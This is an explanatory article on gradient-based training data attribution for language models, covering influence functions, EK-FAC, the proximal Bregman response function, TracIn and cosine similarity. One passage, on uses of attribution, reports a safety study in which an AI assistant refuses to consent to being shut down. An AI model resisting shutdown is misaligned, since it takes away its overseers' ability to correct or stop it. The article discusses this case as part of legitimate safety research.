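# Gradient-based data attribution for large language models, and whether it misses the training data behind reasoning

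## What it means to trace a model's behaviour to its training data

Training data attribution scores each example in a language model's training data by how much it contributed to something the trained model does, such as giving a correct answer, making a mistake, borrowing a phrase or behaving in an unwanted way. Gradient-based methods calculate these scores from how each example would change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

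### How a language model learns from text

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is gibberish.

To train the model, a developer runs a passage through it and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so a worse prediction has a higher loss. For example, if "Everest" is one token in the passage "The tallest mountain in the world is Mount Everest" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69. If the probability is 0.99, the loss is 0.01. The loss for the passage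 is the average over all positions.

The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this on new batches of passages a very large number of times. An example can affect the finished model only through these steps. Because all the examples share the same parameters, a step on a passage about the Himalayas also shifts the predictions for a sentence about tax law, usually by a minute amount. The finished model contains no record of which passage moved which parameter, or why, so researchers can't simply look up which training data led to a given behaviour.

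Training starts with pretraining, which uses nearly all of the text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning then continues on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, so that the model behaves like an assistant. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports these proportions for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with fully public training data. Pretraining used about 3.1 billion documents, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement stages used about 1.7 million.

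### The question as a counterfactual

Attribution research mostly starts by asking, in some form, what a model would have done without a given training example. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) ask the reverse question of how the model's behaviour would change if a given sequence were added to the training set.

The first step is to specify the behaviour, usually as a query, which is a prompt together with the model's completion. One query in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) has the prompt "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?" The completion, from a 7-billion-parameter model, names Mount Everest and gives its height as 29,029 feet. A convenient measure of the behaviour is the log-probability of that completion.

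Write f(D) for the log-probability under a model trained on the whole dataset D. Two definitions follow:

- The leave-one-out effect of an example z is f(D) − f(D without z).
- The group effect of a set of examples G is f(D) − f(D without G).

If the completion's log-probability is −2.0 with the example and −2.1 without it, the leave-one-out effect is 0.1, and the example made the completion about 10% more likely. The same definition of a group effect applies to other kinds of model. *GUDA* (2026) uses it for image generators, with an artistic style or a class of pictures as the group.

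Removing one training example can have a very different effect from removing every example that contains the same information. Many web pages give the height of Everest, so a model will very probably still give the right figure if one of them is deleted from its training data, but it has no source for the figure if all of them are. Something similar happens in image generation. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) describes image models designed so that any one training example can be removed exactly, without retraining. As the training set grew, some of the generated images stopped depending on any single example.

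Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that specifying a counterfactual requires three choices: which behaviour to measure, what to do to the example, and how to get from the changed data to a changed model. They tested how much these choices matter on a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough for them to calculate the answers accurately. The rankings of the training data differed depending on whether they removed an example or gave it extra weight, and on whether they measured the query's loss or the raw score behind the prediction. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they estimate different quantities.

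### Why nobody simply retrains the model

Measuring leave-one-out effects directly requires retraining the model once per example, which is infeasible for a large model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's next family of open models, gives about 47 days for pretraining its 32-billion-parameter model on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and about 9 more days for the later stages. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. One run for each of the 3.2 billion documents used to train the earlier OLMo 2 model would cost nearly nine quadrillion dollars.

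Smaller models still take a long time to train. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters once took 15 days on eight processors.

Training is also noisy. It starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) notes that this difference often swamps the effect of removing one example. The remedy is to repeat the training with many random seeds and average the results, which multiplies the compute needed. *LoRIF* (2026) measured true leave-one-out effects for 50 examples in GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each had a different example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

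Gradient-based methods avoid this by using an existing model. They estimate, from gradients, how much the query's log-probability would change if a training example got slightly more weight. This estimate is the example's influence score, and a positive score means the example makes the completion more likely.

The standard check on an attribution estimate is a retraining test, which removes the examples that a method ranks highest, trains the model again, and measures how much its behaviour changes. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, corrupted some training examples, for instance by swapping Italy for Canada, so that the model learned to give false answers. It then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the model. False answers became rarer when attribution methods chose the ten examples than when simpler baselines did. This is good evidence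 that the methods found relevant data. But removing ten examples together measures their combined effect, so a method can pass the test while getting the individual leave-one-out effects wrong.

### Text that causes, text that states, text that resembles

Someone who asks where the Everest answer "came from" could mean any of three things, and people mix them up constantly.

People who ask where a model's answer came from may want the training text that caused it, meaning text without which the model would have answered differently, or they may want text that states or supports the answer, such as an encyclopedia entry giving Everest's height as 29,029 feet. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the first kind of attribution contributive and the second corroborative. Corroboration doesn't depend on the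 model. The same entry would support the same answer from a different model, and it might have been written after either was trained. The links a chatbot prints under an answer are corroborative, and they can point to pages it has just fetched rather than to its training data.

A training passage can make a model more likely to give the right answer without stating the fact. For example, a passage that never mentions a height could still raise the probability of the answer "Everest" by making that word more likely after "Mount". *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving an 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a single sentence and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. Sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average. Sentences picked by the paper's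 gradient-based method raised it by 0.90%, although that method was worse than plain text search at finding sentences that state the fact. One extra step at the end of training is only a proxy for retraining without the sentence, but it is enough to show that whether a sentence states a fact and how much it changes the prediction are different properties.

The third possibility is text that merely resembles the query or the answer. "What is the tallest building in the world and how tall is it?" shares nearly every word with the Everest prompt but contains no information about mountains. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plants distractors of this type in the training data to test which attribution methods wrongly select them. Much of the appeal of measuring resemblance is that it takes little compute. The OLMoTrace system searches trillions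 of tokens for exact matches with a model's output in under five seconds. Its developers warn that users should not read the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

One document can be all three. A page that says "Mount Everest is the tallest mountain in the world, at 29,029 feet" resembles the completion, supports it, and may well have helped to cause it. Only the last of these claims is about training and can be checked with a retraining test.

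### Recalling a fact and reasoning

The Everest query is a case of factual recall. The height cannot be worked out from the question, so the model must have learned it in training, from text that gave the figure or something close to it.

Ruis and colleagues compare such queries with ones like "calculate (7 − 4) * 7, thinking step by step". The same 7-billion-parameter model writes that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 * 7 = 21, and answers 21. The question contains everything needed except the method, which works equally well for (9 − 2) * 5. From here on, "reasoning" means reaching an answer by applying a procedure to the particulars of the question, usually in several steps. "Procedural knowledge" means training text that shows how to carry out such a procedure, whether as a worked example, a formula or code.

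The contrast matters for attribution because the two kinds of answer might depend on training data in different ways. Ruis and colleagues describe two extremes. A model that retrieves its answers would depend heavily on a few specific documents that contain them. A model that has learned a general method would depend slightly on each of many documents, and on largely the same ones for every question of that type. These are hypotheses, which the data may or may not support.

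In practice, the line between recall and reasoning is blurry. Most people know 3 * 7 = 21 by heart, and a language model may too, in which case half of the "reasoning" above is recall. When an OLMo model solved a combinatorics problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Liu and colleagues found one of its calculation steps word for word in the fine-tuning data, though they warn that this doesn't show the model copied it. Some apparent recall also looks like inference. When Chang and colleagues asked their model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top-ranked training passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam, from which "Dutch" is a sensible guess.

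Training doesn't separate factual knowledge from reasoning either. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) observes that models learn knowledge and the ability to manipulate it at the same time, from the same text. So "factual" and "reasoning" are best read as labels for queries, which leave open how the model answers them internally.

### What attribution is for

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) lists uses that include choosing better training data, tracing facts, defending against poisoned data and paying the people who supplied the training data. The most direct use is debugging. If a model keeps making the same mistake, an engineer would want to find and remove the examples that caused it.

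Using attribution to assign credit is more contentious. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that attribution could help writers get recognition or payment and help users avoid plagiarising without knowing it. They also call the problem largely unsolved, and note that commercial providers don't disclose what they trained on. An engineer debugging a model may need only enough of the responsible examples to fix the fault, whereas a fair payment scheme has to find all the contributors.

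Safety researchers want to know where troubling behaviour comes from. Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the training passage with the highest estimated influence was science fiction in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. For a much smaller model, the top passages shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same work, explains that a model that splices together old text should have near-copies of its answer among its most influential examples. If those examples share only a theme with the answer, the model has probably learned something more abstract.

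That inference depends on accurate scores, so it is unreliable if the scores are especially bad at tracing abstract abilities. Can methods that score training examples one at a time, from their gradients, find the data behind a model's reasoning as well as they find the data behind its facts? They may not if reasoning rests on many related examples, each dispensable on its own, because the scores could then miss the examples' combined effect.

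## How influence functions work

To calculate a training example's influence score, influence functions give the example a little extra weight, then work out how far the best parameters shift in response and how much that shift changes the log-probability of the query's completion.

Influence functions come from statistics. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, such as an average that ignores extreme values, and its derivative measures how sensitive that number is to a small change in the data. Statisticians later used similar calculations to find which observations mattered most in a regression, sometimes in datasets with as few as 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought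 the method to deep learning.

### From extra weight to a score

Write θ for the full list of the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training examples. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that make J as small as possible. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The best parameters move from θ* to some nearby point θ* + Δ. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the new best parameters must satisfy

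∇J(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Two approximations make this easy to solve, and both are good when ε is tiny. The slope of J was zero at θ*, so after a short move Δ it is roughly HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which records how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The gradient of L hardly changes over such a short move, so its value at θ* will do. That leaves

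HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H⁻¹, the inverse of H, undoes multiplication by H. The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards higher loss, while extra weight on z moves the parameters towards lower loss on z.

The last step carries the shift over to the query. If f(θ) is the log-probability of the query's completion, a small shift Δ changes it by about ∇f · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

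score(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The query's loss is minus the log-probability of its completion, so the formula has a tidier form in which the minus signs cancel:

score(z) = (query-loss gradient)ᵀ × (inverse Hessian) × (training-loss gradient)

With this sign, helpful examples have positive scores. Published formulas differ in sign, which makes papers harder to compare. Koh and Liang calculate how giving an example extra weight changes the test loss, so their helpful examples have negative scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calculates how removing the example changes the loss, so its helpful examples have positive scores.

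The score is the rate at which the log-probability changes with an example's weight. Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average loss, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N and a predicted log-probability change of −score/N. Adding a second copy should change the log-probability by +score/N.

### What the three factors do

The training-loss gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, extra weight on a training example pulls the parameters. The pull is stronger for examples that the model predicts badly, so these tend to get larger influence scores.

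The query-loss gradient shows which parameter changes affect the behaviour in question. If a training example strongly affects only parameters that have no effect on the Everest answer, its score for that query is zero.

The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply. In a model with two parameters, the loss might curve steeply along the first, with a second derivative of 100, and gently along the second, with a second derivative of 1. An example that pulls equally on both would then shift the second parameter a hundred times as far as the first. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training examples. The loss curves steeply in a direction because moving the parameters that way would sharply raise the loss on other examples. An example therefore has less influence when it pulls in a direction that affects many others than when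 it pulls equally hard in one that affects few.

Leaving out the inverse Hessian can give badly misleading answers. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help the classifier recognise a given test 7, and every training 1 seemed to hurt. The full formula showed that many of the training 7s also hurt, because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the classifier less confident it was a 7.

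Koh and Liang also used the method to debug a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from its training data of about 20,000 patients, and three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its parameters didn't make the reason clear, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children. But when they calculated influence scores for one of the mistakes, the four children left in the training data each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential example. This was a favourable case for the method, because the model was simple and only a few examples were responsible.

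### A small reweighting is not a removal

The formula describes a tiny change in weight, whereas the leave-one-out effect comes from removing an example completely. A model with a single parameter is enough to show the difference. Fit one number t to one training example, whose value is 1, by minimising

½t² + ½(t − 1)²

The first term is fixed and pulls t towards 0. Developers often add a term like this to keep parameters small. The second term is the loss on the example and pulls t towards 1. The two pulls balance at t = 0.5.

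If the behaviour of interest is t itself, its gradient is 1. The gradient of the example's loss is t − 1, which is −0.5 at t = 0.5. The second derivative of the whole expression is 2, with 1 coming from each term. The influence score is therefore −1 × ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25, so a small extra weight ε on the example should raise t by 0.25ε.

The example has a weight of 1 here, so removing it means setting ε to −1. The formula predicts that t will fall by 0.25. In fact only ½t² is left to minimise, so t falls all the way to 0, a change of 0.5. The exact fit for any ε is (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which gives these values:

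| Extra weight ε | Exact fit | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (a second copy) | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| +0.1 | 0.524 | 0.525 |
| −0.1 | 0.474 | 0.475 |
| −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| −1 (removal) | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The estimate is very accurate for small changes in the example's weight but wrong by a factor of two for removal. The formula uses a second derivative of 2 throughout, and half of that comes from the example itself. As the example loses weight, the second derivative falls, so the same gradient moves t further. Once the example is gone, the second derivative is 1, and dividing 0.5 by 1 gives the right answer.

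In a large training set, a single example usually contributes very little of the total curvature, so the error should be much smaller. Koh and Liang tested this with a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one test error and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

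### Where large networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, that this minimum is unique, and that the Hessian has an inverse. The digit classifier met these conditions, but large language models don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

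One problem is that a large network usually has many equally good settings of its parameters. For example, if a model has two parameters, a and b, and the loss ½(a + b − 1)², any pair that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. Extra weight on a training example may determine how a + b should change, but not how to divide that change between a and b. The Hessian of this loss has no inverse, because the loss is flat in the direction where one parameter rises by as much as the other falls. A network with billions of parameters can have many such flat directions.

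Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. The slope at that point is not zero, and in some directions the loss surface may bend downwards, like the top of a hill. The formula divides by the curvature, so negative curvature gives a shift in the wrong direction.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the curvatures in three directions are 100, 1 and 0.01, and λ is 0.1. Without damping, the formula multiplies an example's pull by 0.01, 1 and 100. With damping, the multipliers are about 0.01, 0.91 and 9.1. The multiplier for the steep direction hardly changes, but the one for the nearly flat direction shrinks by about 90%. If the curvature were exactly zero, the original formula would divide by zero, but the damped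 multiplier would be 10.

Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance the parameters move. This stabilizes the calculation but also changes the score. In the one-number example, damping of λ = 2 cuts the influence estimate from 0.25 to 0.125, although the data and the fit are unchanged.

Koh and Liang tried damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by removing an example and continuing to train the already trained network instead of retraining from scratch, which makes a large difference.

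More recent work usually makes a second repair and replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. A network first turns its parameters into outputs, and the loss then turns those outputs into a number. G keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the outputs as if they changed in a straight line when the parameters move. With the standard loss for language models, this guarantees that no direction has negative curvature. G + λI therefore always has an inverse, and the score becomes

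score(z) = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

where θˢ stands for the parameters at which training actually stopped.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to explain why influence estimates so often disagree with retraining in neural networks. They divided the disagreement into five parts:

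- Retraining starts again from the initial parameters, while the influence estimate starts from the finished model. If there are many good solutions, the two can end up at different ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values, and ordinary retraining doesn't.
- If the model had not finished converging, more training would change it even with no change to the data.
- The formula follows a straight line, while the true response may curve, as it does in the one-number example.
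- Software can only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

In every neural network Bae and colleagues tested, the first three parts were larger than the last two. They therefore attribute most of the disagreement to the formula estimating a different quantity, rather than to calculation error. They defined this new quantity, which the formula approximates fairly accurately.

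They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters θ that minimise the sum of three terms:

(average change in the training predictions) + ε L(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term uses a Bregman divergence to measure how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the finished model. This divergence is the gap between the loss at the new outputs and a linear approximation of that loss around the old outputs. For language models, minimising it means training the model to reproduce the finished model's predictions instead of the real next tokens. The second term adds weight to the example z, or removes weight if ε is negative. The third term is the damping penalty.

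The PBRF describes how the model would change if its loss on one example were pushed slightly down or up while its other predictions and its parameters changed as little as possible. When ε is zero, the finished model already minimises this expression, even if training had not converged, so a true minimum of the training loss isn't needed. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for this objective, meaning the rate of change at ε = 0. For larger changes, the formula is still a straight-line estimate. The one-number example has a true minimum and no damping, so its PBRF agrees with retraining, and the whole gap between 0.25 and 0.5 comes from the straight-line estimate.

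Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with both kinds of retraining and with the PBRF. They trained several networks on handwritten digits, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, and measured the change in test loss. These are the correlations with the influence estimates:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
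| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions is a small sample, and removing a random digit has so little effect that noise may explain part of the mismatch with retraining, but the contrast is still hard to dismiss. The match with the PBRF is also imperfect. The rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52, so the method often put examples in the wrong order. Bae and colleagues also tested a two-layer language model, where incomplete convergence was the largest source of disagreement with retraining.

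How much this matters depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. They also see an advantage in ignoring the effects of longer training, because someone who asks about an example wants to know what that example did. This defence is reasonable for debugging, but weaker for anyone who wants to know what the model would have learned without a piece of text, because the PBRF penalises changes to predictions on all the training data, including any other text that teaches the same thing.

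Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) give a related interpretation in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They train the finished model a little further with and without the example, and average the difference over several runs. Influence functions approximate this difference, and the derivation doesn't require a convex loss or a true minimum. If the model has not converged, the derivation produces an extra term that standard implementations leave out. In experiments with tables, images and text, influence functions remained fairly stable as the further training went on, but they never matched its results as closely as simpler methods without a Hessian did at their best. Changing what influence functions are meant to approximate therefore doesn't guarantee accurate scores.

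### How EK-FAC makes the inverse computable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix by starting with an approximate answer and repeatedly correcting it. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer can take thousands of corrections, and the process must be repeated for every query.

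EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the matrix with a much smaller approximation that is easy to invert. Researchers fit the approximation once for each model and can then use it for any number of queries. EK-FAC simplifies the matrix in three ways.

EK-FAC first treats the layers of the network as independent. Each layer has its own weights, and EK-FAC ignores the entries of G that link weights in different layers. This splits one enormous matrix into separate blocks, one for each layer.

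A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so even one block has 16 trillion entries. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced a smaller approximation of the block, called K-FAC, to speed up training. Each weight connects one input to one output, and its gradient is the input's value times the gradient at the output. Each entry in the block is for a pair of weights. The entry is the average, over the data, of the product of their two inputs times the product of their two output gradients. K-FAC averages the two products separately, then multiplies the averages.

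This is exact only if the two products are unrelated. Suppose the input product is 1 and the output-gradient product is 3 for one token, and they are 3 and 1 for another. Multiplied together, they average 3, but K-FAC multiplies their separate averages and gives 2 × 2 = 4. In exchange for such errors, K-FAC needs only a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix for the inputs and a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix for the output gradients, with 17 million entries in total. The approximate block is the Kronecker product of the two matrices, in which each entry of one multiplies a full copy of the other. Inverting the block requires inverting only the two small matrices.

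The last step corrects the eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a curvature matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of curvature in that direction. The two small matrices together define 4 million directions for the layer, and K-FAC estimates the curvature in each by multiplying an eigenvalue of one matrix by an eigenvalue of the other. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) keeps these directions but measures the curvature in each one directly, as the average squared gradient along it. Damping then adds λ to each measurement.

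George and colleagues proved that the corrected matrix is always at least as close to the true block as K-FAC's, measured by the squared errors in its entries, but warned that a closer matrix doesn't guarantee a better answer after inversion. Another reason to make the correction in language models is that a passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens, which are related to each other. Grosse and colleagues fitted the two small matrices as if the tokens were independent, then used whole-passage gradients to measure the curvatures, which captures some of the relationship. The gain may be small in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement in attribution from the correction with compressed gradients in GPT-2-type models, so they used plain K-FAC.

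### Scaling the method to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had applied them to before was an image model with 300 million parameters. They fitted EK-FAC once for each model. For each query, they multiplied the query's gradient by the approximate inverse, then took the dot product of the result with the gradient of every candidate training passage. This order saves a lot of computation because they apply the inverse only once per query, however many passages they score.

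Among other shortcuts, Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only through the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They treated all other parameters as fixed, including those in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They chose the feed-forward layers because these contain most of the parameters and because earlier research had located factual knowledge there. The second reason is weaker for reasoning, which often has to combine information from different parts of a question. They acknowledge that they probably missed some patterns of influence.

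*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a tiny model with about 1.6 million feed-forward and attention parameters. Leaving attention out of the calculation lowered its accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper describes that drop as acceptable for large models, but it is hard to know whether the drop would be similar in a model thousands of times bigger. For their largest model, Grosse and colleagues also split each of EK-FAC's small matrices into two independent blocks to save memory. In the 810-million-parameter model, this type of split slightly changed the influence scores.

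Once the inverse is manageable, the largest remaining computation is calculating a gradient for every candidate passage. Searching all the pretraining data for a single query would cost as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. They reduced this cost in two ways.

One method was to filter the data first. Grosse and colleagues used a version of BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, to select 10,000 passages for each query, and calculated influence only for those. At 512 tokens per passage, each query required gradients for about 5 million tokens. This filter has a serious drawback for studying abstract abilities, because it removes relevant passages that share few words with the query. Grosse and colleagues say that it would hide some of the most interesting patterns.

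The other was to scan unfiltered passages for many queries at once. A passage's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one calculation works for all of them, provided the query gradients fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed these gradients enough to hold hundreds of them, with very little effect on the scores. They scanned at least 10 million passages, or about 5 billion tokens. If a hundred queries share such a scan, it takes 100,000 passage gradients per query, ten times as many as with the filter. The scan covered only a fraction of the pretraining data, so it probably missed some passages with higher scores than any it found.

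The published lists of top passages also reflect a judgement about which results are plausible. Because the score is a sum over layers and tokens, it is possible to see which tokens in a passage contributed to it. Passages whose scores came from just a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues left most of them out of the published examples. The researchers don't know whether such passages are errors or real influences.

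Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute. They leave open how well the PBRF reflects actual training, and they expect the method to miss some kinds of learning altogether. The Gauss-Newton approximation treats outputs as changing linearly with the parameters, so it can't represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. They give the example of the formation of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text.

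## How gradient-similarity methods work

Gradient-similarity methods score a training example by how well its gradient lines up with the query's gradient. The simplest version is the influence formula without the inverse Hessian:

score(z) = (query-loss gradient) · (training-loss gradient)

This dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The score is positive if a training step on the example would also lower the query's loss, and negative if the step would raise that loss.

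Leaving out the inverse Hessian amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Very heavy damping has almost the same effect, because when λ is far larger than any curvature in H, H + λI is nearly λI, and its inverse divides every score by λ without changing the ranking. Wei and colleagues derive both kinds of score from further training of the finished model. A linear approximation of the training loss gives the dot product, and adding curvature to the approximation gives the influence function.

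*DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact way to calculate the dot product of two texts' gradients for one layer of a network. For every pair of tokens, one from each text, the method multiplies the similarity of their inputs to the layer by the similarity of their output gradients, then adds up the products. A pair therefore contributes a lot only if the layer receives similar inputs for both tokens and its output needs similar corrections for both. The inputs to deeper layers are the network's internal representations, so in principle two texts can score highly without sharing a word.

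### From one training step to TracIn

The dot product also has a direct meaning in terms of training. One step of gradient descent on example z, with learning rate η, changes the parameters from θ to θ − η∇L(z, θ). For a small step, the query's loss falls by about

η × (query-loss gradient) · (training-loss gradient)

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a dot product of 3, for instance, it falls by about 0.03.

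*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up the estimated falls in the query's loss over every training step that used the example. In the idealised version, each step uses one example and TracIn records the actual change in the query's loss, so the changes from all steps add up to its total fall over training. If a step uses a batch of b examples, each example gets 1/b of its own estimated effect.

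The idealised version is impractical, because someone would have to choose the query before training or replay the whole run. TracIn instead uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

score(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(query, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the parameters at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. The formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints.

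Garima and colleagues tested the one-step approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. The choice of checkpoint mattered more, and a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients become tiny once the loss stops falling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that relying on a few checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

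In another test, Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the images in a training set the wrong label, then ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. But the dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so this test mostly measures how well a method finds examples with large gradients. It is little evidence of whether TracIn can find the training examples that influenced a model's response to a query.

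The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the idealised assumptions unrealistic because developers train on batches and usually use more complex update rules. For example, the Adam optimiser rescales the step for each parameter, so an accurate version of TracIn would have to use the rescaled step instead of the raw gradient.

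Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of deleting a page, which may be zero if the training data contains near copies of it. Garima and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the leave-one-out definition. TracIn instead divides credit for what happened during training, so each copy can get a share. This helps find the source of a behaviour, but the score does not predict the effect of deleting the page.

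### Why long gradients dominate, and what cosine changes

The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. Examples that the model predicts badly tend to have long gradients, so they can get large positive or negative scores for many unrelated queries. Garima and colleagues saw this with a text classifier and removed misclassified examples from their results to see a clearer pattern. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also mentions the concern that outliers with very large gradients get inflated scores.

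A common remedy is to divide the dot product by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The query's length is the same for every training example, so only the division by the training example's length can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 0):

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
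| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| B | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.92 |

A ranks first by dot product and B ranks first by cosine. A single training step on A would lower the query's loss two and a half times as much as a step on B, but the step on A would mostly change the second parameter, which has no effect on the query. The dot product is therefore better for estimating how much an example affected the query, and the cosine is better for finding examples that are mostly about the same thing as the query.

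Cosine similarity also introduces distortions. If the model already predicts a text almost perfectly, the text's gradient is close to zero and a training step on it would change the model very little, but the gradient's cosine similarity with another gradient can still be near 1.

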